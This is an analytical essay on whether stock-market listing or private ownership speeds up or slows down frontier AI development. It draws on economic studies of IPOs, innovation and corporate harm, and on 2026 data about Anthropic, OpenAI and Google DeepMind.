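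Suppose a conventional project is certain to be worth 100. An exploratory project has a 25% chance of being worth 300 and a 75% chance of being worth 20, for an average of 90. If the company is listed, everyone learns the result at the same time and the owners get 90 on average from exploring, so they choose the conventional project.

If the company is private, only the insiders learn the result at first. Suppose half of them need cash and sell their shares whatever the result, while the other half sell only after bad news. Buyers who understand this can pay 60 a share and break even. An insider who doesn't need cash keeps the shares after good news and sells them for 60 after bad news. This brings in 120 a share on average, with 75 coming from the good outcome and 45 from the bad one. That insider now prefers to explore, even though the exploratory project is worth less. The gain comes from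 buyers, who overpay for the bad shares, and from insiders who had to sell good shares for less than they were worth.

OpenAI seems to fit the theory in one respect, because it appeared to move from exploring to exploiting as its listing approached. In a memo, its president, Greg Brockman, told staff to favour projects that pay off within six months over those that take two years, and to treat "time-discounted revenue" as the company's most important measure. He also said OpenAI would keep making some long-term bets and investing to stay at the frontier of reasoning models. Competition from Anthropic and a shortage of cash could explain the memo just as well.

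Anthropic fits this pattern less well, because it listed while telling investors that its business depends on AI that helps to build better AI, which is among the most exploratory kinds of corporate research.

The model also leaves out some features of AI companies. Customers test a new AI model within hours of its release, so insiders can't hide a failed product for long, though they may know for months that an unreleased one has disappointed. Buyers in a tender offer can ask to see the company's accounts before buying.

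Exploratory research is not necessarily slow or safe, either. A private developer that tolerates failure might spend a year on a new method for controlling AI systems or on a risky attempt to build a much more capable system. In Gan's formula, the second choice could raise the contest sensitivity k, because a breakthrough that rivals can't quickly copy would make a lead worth more.

### Easier to slow down, easier to hide

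Being private gave OpenAI room to slow down in 2026 but did not remove the pressure on its business. In August Altman told TIME that the company was slowing down after some missteps, according to ThePrint's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is slowing down* (2026), and it had no public share price that could fall in response. In December, still private, OpenAI was setting six-month goals and preparing for what Brockman called "increasing scrutiny" of its business. He told staff to accept the pressures of running a disciplined business but resist those that "get in the way of the mission", according to Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads*. A company can feel pressure from the stock market months before it lists, and private investors also apply plenty of pressure.

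Staying private also means that OpenAI can collect Amazon's conditional $35 billion only by building artificial general intelligence. The money equals about nine months of OpenAI's cash spending in 2026. Delaying a listing to protect safety therefore gives OpenAI a small reason to build the technology faster, unless the two companies renegotiate.

A private developer can also hide that it is speeding up. Altman described this danger the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. Asked whether Anthropic's approach was safe, he said he didn't know, "and I think they also don't really know what we're doing", according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*. He said racing in this "fog of war" was bad. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms find restraint harder to sustain when a rival can race unnoticed, which supports his concern.

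Rivals learn only a little more about an AI company when it lists. They can read about Anthropic's revenue, losses and computing contracts, but quarterly accounts don't show how strong its unreleased models are.

However, listing may make a promise of caution harder to break. Shareholders can sue a listed company if it misleads them and its share price falls when the truth comes out. Amodei promised at the Nasdaq opening bell to pace the training of AI systems, so Anthropic would run some legal risk by secretly racing. But shareholders would have no losses to sue over if the secret race led to a better model and a higher share price.

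Outside evaluators with access to a company's internal models could see much more than investors can. In September, while Anthropic was preparing to list, Amodei committed the company to giving such evaluators permanent, employee-level access. In November, after postponing its own listing, OpenAI announced that it was bringing in researchers from METR and Apollo Research to evaluate its models.

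## What studies of other industries show

By early December 2026 Anthropic had been a listed company for just over two weeks, too short a time to show how a listing affects an AI developer. Economists have spent years comparing private and listed companies in other industries. Their work bears on whether the stock market makes managers impatient, and on whether private companies do more or less harm to other people than listed ones. They measured patents, research budgets, gas wells, injuries and emissions, none of which is quite like the pace of AI development.

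These comparisons are difficult because companies choose whether and when to list. Suppose other inventors usually cite a young company's patents 100 times a year, but after a breakthrough they cite them 150 times in one year. The owners list the company that year, when buyers will pay the most, and afterwards the citations fall back to 100. A before-and-after comparison would show a drop of a third, even though the listing didn't cause it. Economists call this selection bias, which arises when the companies that list differ from the others in some way that also affects the result.

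Companies that stay private can be unusual too. *Organization Capital, Large Startups, and the Dearth of IPOs* describes startups that rely on organisation capital, roughly the know-how built into a company's staff and routines, to grow through digital technology. After a legal change strengthened protection for this know-how, such startups became more likely to stay private and grow large. A simple comparison of big private technology companies with listed ones would therefore partly reflect differences in the kind of business, not just in ownership.

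### Companies that nearly listed

*Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (Bernstein, 2015) compared companies that completed an IPO with companies that filed for one and then withdrew. Both groups had wanted to list at about the same stage of development, so companies that listed at their peak should have counterparts that peaked but stayed private. Bernstein's plain-language account, *Innovator's Dilemma* (2017), describes a sample of nearly 2,000 technology companies and about 45,000 patents, from three years before the filing to five years after.

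Companies also choose whether to withdraw, and weaker ones may be more likely to do so. Bernstein therefore looked at how the Nasdaq index moved in the two months after each filing. A company that files just before the index falls is more likely to withdraw, and the fall has no obvious connection with the quality of its research. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the calculation.

| | Index rose after filing | Index fell after filing |
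|---|---|---|
| Companies that completed the IPO | 90 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Average citations per patent, later | 6.4 | 7.2 |

The fall in the index kept 20 more of every 100 companies private, and the group's average was 0.8 citations per patent higher. If the index affected research only by changing which companies listed, those 20 companies account for the whole difference, so staying private raised their average by 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4 citations per patent. In this example, private companies average 10 citations per patent and listed ones average 6, which is 40% fewer.

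Bernstein's actual estimate was also a drop of about 40%. The number of patents did not change, so the companies seem to have moved from risky ideas to safer ones without doing less research. Bernstein also checked movements in the index outside the two-month window, when they could no longer affect the decision to list, and found no link with later research.

Bernstein's estimate applies to companies whose plans to list depend on the state of the market. Anthropic is probably not one of them, because it listed while AI shares were falling. OpenAI may be a closer match, since it reportedly refused to list for less than $1 trillion. But if OpenAI delayed mainly because of safety, then its research influenced the choice, and Bernstein's method tries to exclude that influence.

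Patents also capture little of what a frontier developer learns, because the developer can keep its training methods secret. Bernstein's findings about inventors may apply better to AI developers. Inventors were about 18% more likely to leave after a listing, and those who left often started new companies. The quality of work by those who stayed fell by 48%. The listed companies hired new inventors and bought other companies, and about 30% of their patents in the five years after the IPO came from these purchases. ITIF's *Private Target M&As Heightened Expected Innovation Outcomes Versus Public Targets* (2026) describes research by Siti Farida and colleagues, who found that listed companies' purchases of private companies led to better innovation than their purchases of other listed companies.

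If employees who became rich from a listing founded another frontier developer, the race could speed up, as it does in Gan's model when a fourth developer joins. But few people can raise the billions this would take, and OpenAI's employees have already been able to sell shares without a listing.

Bernstein found some evidence that managers of listed companies avoid bold projects because they fear losing their jobs. This effect should be weaker at Anthropic, where ordinary shareholders can't replace the board.

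### New ideas and familiar ones

Companies that list are often young, and the years around an IPO are unusual. In *Innovation Strategy of Private Firms*, Gao, Hsu and Li (2017) instead studied mature American companies that held patents and never switched between private and listed. Their main sample covered 2,426 listed companies and 829 private ones from 1997 to 2008.

One study classed a patent as exploratory if at least 80% of the earlier patents it cited were new to the company, meaning they were neither the company's own nor cited by its patents in the previous five years. Private companies' patents were more exploratory than listed companies' and covered a broader range of knowledge. Listed companies built more on what they already knew and entered fewer fields that were new to them.

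Gao and colleagues tried four ways of dealing with selection. They matched private companies with similar listed ones, followed companies through an IPO, used local rates of share ownership to predict whether a company would be listed, and repeated the comparison of completed and withdrawn IPOs. The difference between private and listed companies remained each time.

They argue that a shorter investment horizon explains much of the gap between listed and private companies. The gap was wider for listed companies whose chief executives could sell their shares sooner, which were more exposed to a hostile takeover, or whose shareholders were more likely to buy and sell quickly. Anthropic is safe from a hostile takeover while its founders control the general vote, so it should behave more like the listed companies with a long horizon, which differed less from private companies.

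The private companies in this sample were not much like OpenAI. About 93% were in the data because American rules at the time required companies with more than $10 million in assets and at least 500 shareholders to publish accounts. Few had much venture capital or private equity funding. The result therefore provides some evidence about companies that avoid stock market pressure while still publishing their finances, but little about the effects of secrecy or of impatient private investors.

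Researchers also disagree about whether private companies explore more. Some later research finds that listed companies do, with the explanation that easier access to money outweighs the pressure on managers. A shift towards familiar ideas would not necessarily slow AI development either. The conventional project at a frontier developer may be to train the next model in much the same way with more computing power. A listed developer that avoided risky ideas could do this as fast as a private one, or faster if it gave up slower, more speculative work to fund it.

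### Companies that need outside money

Anthropic and OpenAI need far more money than their customers bring in, so the effect of a stock market listing may depend on how the company spends the money it raises. Acharya and Xu's *Financial Dependence and Innovation* measures an industry's need for outside money as the share of capital spending that its companies can't cover from their own cash flow. A company that generates $2 billion in cash and invests $10 billion relies on outside money for 80% of its investment. Biotechnology companies rely heavily on outside money, and tobacco companies much less.

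Acharya and Xu studied 2,392 private and 8,863 listed American companies from 1994 to 2004. They matched 2,214 of the private companies with the listed company closest in size in the same industry. In industries that needed outside money, listed companies had about 66% more patents than private ones, and their patents were of better quality. In industries that could pay for their own investment, there was no reliable difference between the two groups.

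The 66% figure is corrected for selection. Acharya and Xu first used each company's features to estimate how likely it was to be listed, then used the result to adjust for reasons for listing that they couldn't observe. This adjustment depends on the mathematical form of the first step, so it is less convincing than evidence from an outside event that pushes some companies onto or off the exchange.

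Acharya and Xu compared companies just above and just below Nasdaq's minimum listing requirements. Between 1997 and 2001, a company had to keep its share price at $1 or more to stay listed. It also needed net tangible assets above $2 million, a market value above $35 million or annual profit above $500,000. Companies just below the line were much like those just above it but more likely to leave the exchange. In industries that relied on outside money, they had lower research spending and fewer patents over the following three years, while other industries showed no such drop. Acharya and Xu also found no drop when they tested made-up thresholds and delisting years.

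The test is good evidence about very small companies, but Anthropic's market value on its first day of trading was about 50,000 times Nasdaq's $35 million minimum. A company delisted from Nasdaq may lose almost all access to shareholders' money, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI both raised vast sums while private. A listing should matter less to a developer with backers like theirs, at least until it needs more money than they will provide.

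Natural gas is a standard product, so a higher price improves the prospects of every producer. Gilje and Taillard (2016), in *Do Private Firms Invest Differently than Public Firms?*, examined 74,670 individual gas drilling projects and found that private producers responded less than listed ones when opportunities changed.

*Do Public Firms Invest Differently than Private Firms?* (2012), an early draft of a later published paper, compares how private and listed gas producers responded to discoveries of shale gas, which is expensive to extract. A discovery in one county improves the prospects of producers there for reasons unrelated to whether they are listed. In the draft, private producers reacted significantly less to these discoveries, and differences in company size or product markets did not explain why. The published abstract adds that private producers did adjust their drilling when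 it took little capital. They did not increase drilling that required a lot of capital, and sold those projects to listed companies instead.

Training a frontier model is much more like shale drilling than like drilling a cheap well. If AI developers behave like gas producers, a listed developer would spend more after a breakthrough than a private one, and the frontier would advance faster. This seems to me the most relevant warning in these studies for anyone who wants OpenAI to go public to make it more cautious. But private gas producers can't raise money on OpenAI's scale, so the spending gap between private and listed developers is probably smaller in AI than in gas.

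### Impatience can also slow research

The gas results contradict a well-known study of the whole American economy. *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist, 2014) found that listed companies invested less than similar private ones and responded less to new opportunities. The researchers attribute this to stock market pressure for quick profits. Their database covered around 300,000 firm-years (one company observed for one year) between 2001 and 2011, according to Asker and Ljungqvist's *Public Companies Exhibit Investment Myopia*.

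To separate the effect of a listing from the effect of new money, the study also followed companies that raised no money for themselves and listed only so that existing owners could cash out. These companies responded more to new opportunities before the IPO than after it, when they behaved like similar companies that were already listed. The comparison is careful, but it deliberately leaves out the effect of new money, which Anthropic's listing brought in.

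The database also lacks figures for research spending, as Acharya and Xu point out, so these results concern investment more broadly. Federal tax returns do record research spending, and they show a different pattern. In *Do Public and Private Firms Invest Differently?*, Kawano, Patel and Rao (2018) describe a study of these returns that they wrote with Naomi Feldman and Michael Stevens. To make the private and listed samples comparable, they gave more weight to companies that had close counterparts in the other group. The full study, *The Long and the Short of It* (2019), found that listed companies invested more overall, and especially in research. Companies also devoted a larger share of their investment to research after an IPO, and a smaller share after leaving the exchange.

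This method follows the same companies over time, so fixed differences between them can't explain the change, but the timing of the listing still could. A company that plans a large research programme may list to pay for it, in which case the plan caused the listing.

Impatience could affect the pace of AI development because impatient managers invest less in research that pays off late. Suppose a project costs $10 billion now and will be worth $12 billion in three years. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the payoff is worth about $11 billion today, so the company goes ahead. At 10%, a rate that reflects more impatience, it is worth about $9 billion, so the company drops the project.

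In Gan's formula, impatience can only make developers go faster, because they already have their computing power and decide only how to use it. An impatient developer uses it to reach the payoff sooner. Real developers must also decide whether to buy the computing power. Stock market pressure could lead a listed developer to rush out nearly finished models while cutting its spending on models it might finish in 2029. My earlier estimate that quarterly reporting might add 1.75 points to the hurdle leaves out these spending cuts, so it is probably too high.

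### When a competitor lists

A company that goes public might also speed up the race by prompting rivals to do the same. In *IPO Peer Effects*, Aghamolla and Thakor (2021) studied whether drug developers follow their rivals in this way. They identified direct competitors by the diseases their projects targeted, because broad industry labels are a poor guide to which companies compete. A private company was significantly more likely to go public after a direct competitor had recently done so, and the effect was concentrated where competition was strongest.

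A booming stock market could lead rival companies to go public at the same time even if neither was responding to the other. Aghamolla and Thakor separated the effect of a competitor's IPO on a company's decision to go public from such booms and other shocks that affect all companies. Their summary, *Are Companies More Likely to Go Public If Their Competitors Do?* (2021), attributes much of the effect to the money an IPO raises, which lets a company keep up with its rivals and bring its projects closer to market.

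A race for funding can intensify the race for the prize. If one developer raises a large sum and buys more computing power, its rivals' chances of winning fall until they raise money too. Suppose two developers each raise $50 billion by listing their shares. Neither gains on the other, but both can now train stronger models. An owner of only one would still have wanted it to list, because staying private would have left it behind.

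A difference in revenue weakens the parallel between drug companies and AI companies. A drug developer can't sell its product until regulators approve it, so it may have almost no revenue when a rival goes public. Anthropic and OpenAI each bring in tens of billions of dollars a year, so OpenAI could respond to Anthropic's listing by raising prices or borrowing, as well as by selling shares.

Disclosure rules can also lead companies to go public. A legal reform required American drug developers, including private ones, to publish information about their clinical trials. In *Do mandatory disclosure requirements for private firms increase the propensity of going public?* (2021), Aghamolla and Thakor compare companies with many affected projects to companies with few, and find that the more affected companies became significantly more likely to go public. A plausible explanation is that companies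 have less reason to stay private once rivals can see what they are doing.

A law that made all frontier developers publish their safety test results might therefore lead OpenAI to go public sooner. If so, the law's effect on pace would be mixed. It would make it harder for rivals to race in secret, which supports restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but the earlier listing would give OpenAI more money to spend on computing power.

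### Harm to the public

An owner's incentives matter just as much when a company can hurt other people as when it decides what to invent and invest in. Chen and Wittry (2026) point out that governments can't easily observe many of the decisions a company makes to earn a profit. Their example is drug companies that market opioids aggressively and may cause far more harm than they will ever have to pay for. Greenhouse gases are easier to study because there are figures for what companies emit.

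*Corporate governance and pollution externalities of public and private firms* (Shive and Forster, 2019) compared listed and private companies using emissions data from 2007 to 2016. Independent private companies were less likely than listed ones to pollute or to receive penalties from the Environmental Protection Agency. Private companies owned by private equity funds and similar investors were no different from listed companies. OpenAI has no single sponsor, but most of its shares belong to outside investors who want a return, so it has more in common with the investor-owned companies than with the independent ones.

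Shive and Forster had no event that made some companies go public at random, so they compared companies of similar size and type in the same industry and place. Those companies could still differ in ways the researchers couldn't observe. For example, a family that expects to live beside its factory for decades might both keep the company private and run it cleanly. Shive called the subject "a very tough question to answer in a general sample of firms", according to Roddel in *Independent, private firms pollute less than public firms, study shows*.

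Economic theory gives a reason to expect the reverse. *Firm Ownership and Pollution* presents a model in which small shareholders want a company to spend more on avoiding harm than large ones do. Suppose a factory pollutes a town of 1,000 people, and a $6,000 filter would spare each of them $10 of harm. A resident who owns 1% of the factory would lose $60 and gain $10, so they would oppose the filter, while a resident who owns 0.1% would lose $6 and gain $10, so they would support it. The 0.1% owner's interests match those of the whole town because they bear one thousandth of both the cost and the harm.

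The model predicts that companies with smaller shareholders will pollute less. Listing usually spreads shares among many small holders, so listed companies should pollute less, but Shive and Forster's results don't easily fit this prediction. Perhaps small shareholders rarely get to decide such things, as they certainly would not at Anthropic. Among listed companies, Shive and Forster found lower emissions at those with larger boards and more mutual fund ownership, and they suggest that closer oversight may reduce harm.

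Pressure to meet profit forecasts can cause harm too. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, studied workplace injuries at listed companies. Stock-market analysts forecast these companies' profits, and narrowly missing a forecast can embarrass managers. Companies that just met or barely beat their forecasts had higher injury rates than those that missed them or beat them comfortably.

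The sample covered 868 companies and 35,350 firm-site-years (one workplace observed for one year). Injury rates were 5 to 15% higher when companies had only just met their earnings forecasts, according to an article by the researchers carried in MEC&F Expert Engineers' *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (2017). OHS Insider's *New Study Finds Efforts to Meet Financial Benchmarks May Undermine Safety* puts the rate at about one worker injured in every 24, compared with one in 27 elsewhere. These companies also had heavier workloads and made unusual cuts to discretionary spending, which includes safety training.

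Every company in this comparison was listed, so differences between companies that go public and those that stay private can't explain the result. But a late rush of orders could both help a company just reach its forecast and cause injuries, whether or not anyone was watching the forecast. The result also can't show whether listed companies are more dangerous than private ones. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports that injury rates were lower at companies with more analysts following them, and that managers of those companies talked about safety more often on calls with investors. The same analysts may therefore both create pressure and discourage carelessness.

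An AI developer under this kind of pressure might cut safety testing late in a quarter so that revenue from a new model arrives before the quarter ends. Analysts can count injuries from public records, but they know much less about skipped tests, so I expect the pressure to carry over to AI more fully than the monitoring.

Nuclear power is the closest parallel to the danger that worries AI researchers, because a small mistake can lead to a disaster. American electricity companies sold roughly half of the country's commercial reactors to independent power producers after states opened their electricity markets to competition. The new owners sold power at market prices instead of prices set by regulators, so they kept more of any gain from running a plant harder. Some policymakers feared they would neglect safety.

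Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, found instead that safety improved after the sales, even though the plants generated more electricity. In an article for LSE (2014), Hausman lists fewer fires, fewer unplanned power changes that indicate a malfunction, fewer serious enforcement actions and less worker exposure to radiation.

Hausman compared the change in unsafe events at the plants that were sold with the change at the others over the same period, a method called difference-in-differences. For example, if unsafe events fell from ten a year to six at the sold plants and from ten to eight at the rest, the estimated effect of the sales would be two fewer a year. The method accounts for lasting differences in safety between plants, but assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the sales. The estimates are also imprecise because unsafe events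 are rare.

The sales are evidence about the profit motive rather than stock-market listing, because they did not turn listed companies into private ones. They weaken the view that owners who gain more from output will always take more risk. A reactor earns nothing while it is shut for repairs, so a profit-seeking owner gains from preventing small faults. But an AI developer can usually keep selling its existing models while it trains a dangerous new one.

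Hausman's data could not have shown whether the sales made a meltdown more likely. If 50 reactors ran for ten years after their sale, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a severe accident per year, the expected number of accidents would be 0.05. If the new owners had doubled the risk, it would be 0.1, and the most likely number would still be zero. Owners might prevent the faults that cost them money every year and still neglect a disaster that would probably never happen while they owned the plant.

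The nuclear industry also has a regulator that licenses every reactor, inspects it and can order it to shut down, whoever owns it. This oversight may have stopped the new owners from cutting costs in dangerous ways. Frontier developers have no regulator with comparable powers over training, so their owners' incentives matter more.

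## What the record of AI developers shows

If ownership affects the pace of AI development, developers with different owners should move at different speeds. In December 2026 there are about a dozen companies to compare, and two of them, SpaceX and Anthropic, went public within the past six months. Outsiders have rarely measured how fast any developer is improving its models.

### Two measurements of speed

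METR studied Anthropic's internal data from mid-August to late October 2026 and interviewed about 15 of its staff. It found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models, including some unreleased ones, had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), as thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up, and thought that AI's help with research probably explained most of it.

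In its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own research. The Russian news article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) gives the figures. An internal index based on 92 tests rose by 0.118 points a month after 1 April 2026, compared with 0.091 before. This is about 30% faster, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. AI wrote more than 75% of DeepMind's working code, but people still had to correct about 88% of changes.

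Anthropic was private throughout the period METR studied, and Alphabet has been listed for more than twenty years, but the two figures can't show that private developers speed up more. METR said it would not be surprised if Anthropic's true rate were closer to 1.3 times its old one, the same ratio Google's index suggests for Google.

Both figures also compare a company with its own past. A developer whose score used to rise by 5 points a year and now rises by 9.5 has sped up 1.9 times, but it is still improving more slowly than one whose yearly gain went from 10 points to 13. Anthropic and Google use different sets of tests, so these numbers can't show which is improving faster.

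Google's leaders have sounded less restrained about AI self-improvement than its safety report, which drew on a survey of 12 senior staff. In the week Argon opened to the public, co-founder Sergey Brin said that Gemini models were already helping to create the next version of themselves. In late November DeepMind's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, credited this self-improvement with speeding up the company's progress, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026). He may have been describing models that came after the October report. But executives of a listed company also speak to investors, who like to hear that the company is catching up.

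Private ownership did not make Anthropic's public statements more reliable. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR concluded Anthropic's August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

Some of the acceleration seems unrelated to company ownership. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* describes a clear speed-up on several measures around the time developers began releasing reasoning models in 2024. These models work through a problem in steps before answering, and both private and listed developers adopted the method.

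### Releases and spending

Release dates leave out too much to substitute for inside information. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three models between July and October 2026 that it had not released when METR reported on them. A document Anthropic published with one of its Haiku models had earlier estimated the speed-up in development at about 1.7 times. Adding the newer internal models raised the estimate to 1.9.

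The US government also affected the timing of releases in 2026. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" because the government wanted to assess it, then launched it for everyone on 9 July. The government had already asked Anthropic to restrict access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of their hacking abilities. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is Google’s most ambitious AI model yet* reports that Google planned to keep Argon from most customers until government agencies and a small group of partners had finished testing it. At the time, two of these developers were private and one was listed, so the delays are weak evidence of what their owners wanted.

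Spending is no better a guide to the pace of development. Alphabet expects to spend about $205 billion on AI infrastructure and related projects in 2026, after raising its forecast from $190 billion in July (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). That is more than twice what Anthropic raised in its listing, yet Alphabet reported the smaller speed-up. Google attributed Argon's unusually high score to extra investment and computing, while METR ruled out faster growth in training computing as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration.

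Stock-market investors do not seem to want faster AI above all else. Some worried about the cost of Alphabet's spending plans and the return on them, Mint reports. Investors reacted similarly to Meta, whose shares fell about 11% on 30 October 2025 after it forecast much higher spending for the following year. Meta had also just reported a large one-off tax charge, so spending may not explain the whole fall. Alphabet's shares rose that day, although it had also raised its spending plans. Alphabet could point to growing sales of cloud computing to justify its spending, whereas Meta had no cloud business.

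Anthropic's shareholders have the opposite worry. StoneX analyst Fiona Cincotta warned that fewer new data centres could slow Anthropic's development and reduce its future revenue and valuation, The Straits Times reports. The difference makes sense because Alphabet's shareholders already own a very profitable search business whose earnings pay for AI, while Anthropic's own little besides AI. Whether a company is listed may therefore matter less than what else it sells.

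Alphabet raised its spending despite shareholders' complaints. Page and Brin control the votes, so unhappy shareholders can sell their shares but can't stop the programme. Any influence they have on its pace would have to come through the share price.

Shareholders can also put proposals to a vote at the annual meeting, though the result usually doesn't bind the company. Those who have filed proposals about AI at Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta mostly asked for reports on misinformation or training data, not for slower development. Founders' votes also make the results hard to interpret. If founders cast 60% of the votes against a proposal for longer safety testing, and half of the remaining votes support it, the company would report only 20% in favour, even though its other owners were evenly divided. A vote at Microsoft, where every share carries the same voting power, would show more clearly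 what ordinary owners want.

### Grades for safety

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares the safety practices of nine AI developers. Seven experts graded them on 37 indicators, including how they test for dangerous abilities and what they publish. The scale runs from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+. The index covers evidence up to 3 June 2026, before SpaceX and Anthropic went public.

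| Developer | Score | Grade since winter 2025 | Ownership on 3 June 2026 | Ownership in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | Unchanged | Private | Listed |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | Fell | Private | Private |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | Unchanged | Listed | Listed |
| Meta | 1.32 | Rose | Listed | Listed |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 0.88 | Fell | Listed | Listed |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | Unchanged | Listed | Listed |
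| xAI | 0.65 | Fell | Private | Listed, through SpaceX |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | Fell | Private | Private |
| Mistral | 0.33 | No earlier grade | Private | Private |

When developers are grouped by their ownership in June, the five private ones have an average safety grade of 1.28 and the four listed ones 1.27. The private group contains both the best and the worst grades. Grouping them by their ownership in December, with the same grades, raises the listed average to 1.40 and lowers the private average to 1.03. Listing then looks safer, but only because two companies moved from the private group to the listed one.

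Grade changes since winter slightly favour listed companies. Grades fell at three of the four private developers that had an earlier grade and at one of the four listed ones, and rose only at Meta. But the reviewers mostly gave reasons other than ownership. They attributed the ratings of all three Chinese developers largely to China's regulations and found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team.

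Companies that publish financial accounts do not seem to be more open about safety. Anthropic received a B+ for sharing information while it was still private, and OpenAI received a B−, the same grade as Google DeepMind. Meta, which has published audited accounts for over a decade, received a D+. Securities law requires companies to report what matters to investors, which may not include the results of tests for dangerous behaviour.

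The reviewers' most serious finding was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, which include both kinds of company, had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models came close to a danger threshold. Some made their promises depend on what competitors do, according to the Future of Life Institute. Gan's model would predict roughly this, because its contest term depends on having rivals and all four companies have the same ones.

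### Anthropic before and after its listing

Anthropic is the only developer whose conduct outsiders can follow in some detail both before and after a listing. In February 2026, four months before it filed a draft prospectus, it removed the commitment to pause unilaterally from its safety policy. Competition is a simpler explanation than preparing for investors, because it would also explain why OpenAI, Google and Meta weakened their promises, though Google and Meta had been listed for years.

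In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Dario Amodei responded with an essay urging the industry to slow down. METR, whose study was under way at the time, soon reported that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace. Amodei was asking all the developers to slow down together, so the increase does not strictly contradict his essay.

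At the listing on 19 November, Amodei made a stronger promise that Anthropic would pace both training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", and would not give in to business or political pressure. He argued that the new money made this easier. Anthropic raised another $26 billion in a private placement alongside the public offering, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). A developer with that much cash is less likely to need a new model to pay its bills, at least for a while.

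The promise contains no number, but Amodei came close to giving one on CNBC the same day. The Los Angeles Times reports that he compared recent progress in AI to a driver who used to go at 60 miles an hour and could now go at 200, and said Anthropic might choose to drive at only 90. If 60 stands for the pace before October 2025, METR's central estimate puts Anthropic at about 114 this autumn, and the lowest speed in its likely range of 90 to 168 is the one Amodei described as restraint. On these figures Anthropic would need to slow down to keep to 90, though his comparison was loose and he may have had a later period in mind.

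Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that if a safety decision hurt profits, the share price would react and investors would have reasons to press the company. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic IPO tests AI safety promises as profits loom*, reports that experts are also concerned about the company's wide leeway in deciding how to measure whether it is benefiting society. Anthropic has similar leeway over the pledge, since it decides when it has enough confidence in a model. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers had already asked the company to replace its qualitative danger thresholds with numbers.

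Employees may be a stronger source of pressure than outside shareholders, who have few votes. NPR reports that Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold about $232 billion of its shares. That is an average of about $44 million each, although early employees probably own much more than recent ones. A 10% fall in the share price would cost the average employee over $4 million. At OpenAI in 2023, staff with a share sale at stake helped to reverse the board's decision. Anthropic's staff can now check the value of their shares every day, so they would immediately see what a safety delay cost them.

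A listing also lets founders and employees sell shares, and someone who has already secured a fortune may find it easier to support a costly delay. Non-founder employees could sell up to a tenth of their holdings on the first day. The founders have sold little so far. Dario and Daniela Amodei each sold about $280 million of shares in the first days, according to The Straits Times, a little over 1% of their reported wealth.

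### What the fall in Anthropic's shares can tell

Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, 34% above the $83 offer price. On 24 November they closed at $81.91, their first close below the offer price, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic Had the Biggest IPO Ever. The Trade Is Already Unraveling*. The fall alone does not show that investors were punishing the company for having just promised to go slowly.

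The timing does not fit that explanation. Amodei made his promise before the shares began trading, and they closed that day 17% above the offer price. Investors had also known his views since September, and share prices respond mainly to news.

Most of the fall in Anthropic's share price came during a wider sell-off. The shares fell more than 11% on 20 November, their second day of trading, while the Nasdaq fell more than 3% and lost its gains for the year, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Shares Tank After Huge IPO As the Nasdaq Erases 2026 Gains* (2026). Newly listed technology shares often move more than the market. If Anthropic's typically moved three times as much as the Nasdaq, the market would account for about 9 of those 11 points, but four days of trading are too few to estimate that multiple.

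Anthropic's shares fell on 23 November even though the Nasdaq had its best day since April 2025, so the wider market doesn't explain the fall. Nvidia had just brought back Jensen Huang as chief executive, and he favours open-weight models, which users can download and adapt and which compete with Claude. Jared Carmel of Manhattan Venture Partners blamed the large supply of new shares. SpaceX's shares took 22 trading days to fall below their offer price and Facebook's took only two, though neither company had promised to slow down.

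A better test of how investors view caution would be to compare how the share prices of Anthropic and other AI companies moved on the day Anthropic announced an unexpected delay to a particular model. If only Anthropic's shares fell sharply, it would show that investors thought the delay made the company less valuable. Whether Anthropic then kept to the delay would matter more than the market's reaction.

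### What would count as evidence

The small number of companies limits what anyone can learn about the effects of ownership. Of the five American developers in the safety index, only OpenAI is still private. If it turned out to be the fastest of the five, or the most cautious, either result would occur by chance one time in five. OpenAI also plans to list in 2027, so outsiders may have only a few months to compare a listed Anthropic with a private OpenAI.

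The effect of the listing would also be hard to measure. METR had unusually deep access to a year of data, but its estimate of Anthropic's acceleration still ranged from 1.5 to 2.8. An equally imprecise second study would probably miss a slowdown from the listing of less than about a fifth, or a speedup of less than about half. For comparison, Bernstein used data on nearly 2,000 companies and estimated that a listing reduced the quality of their patents by 40%.

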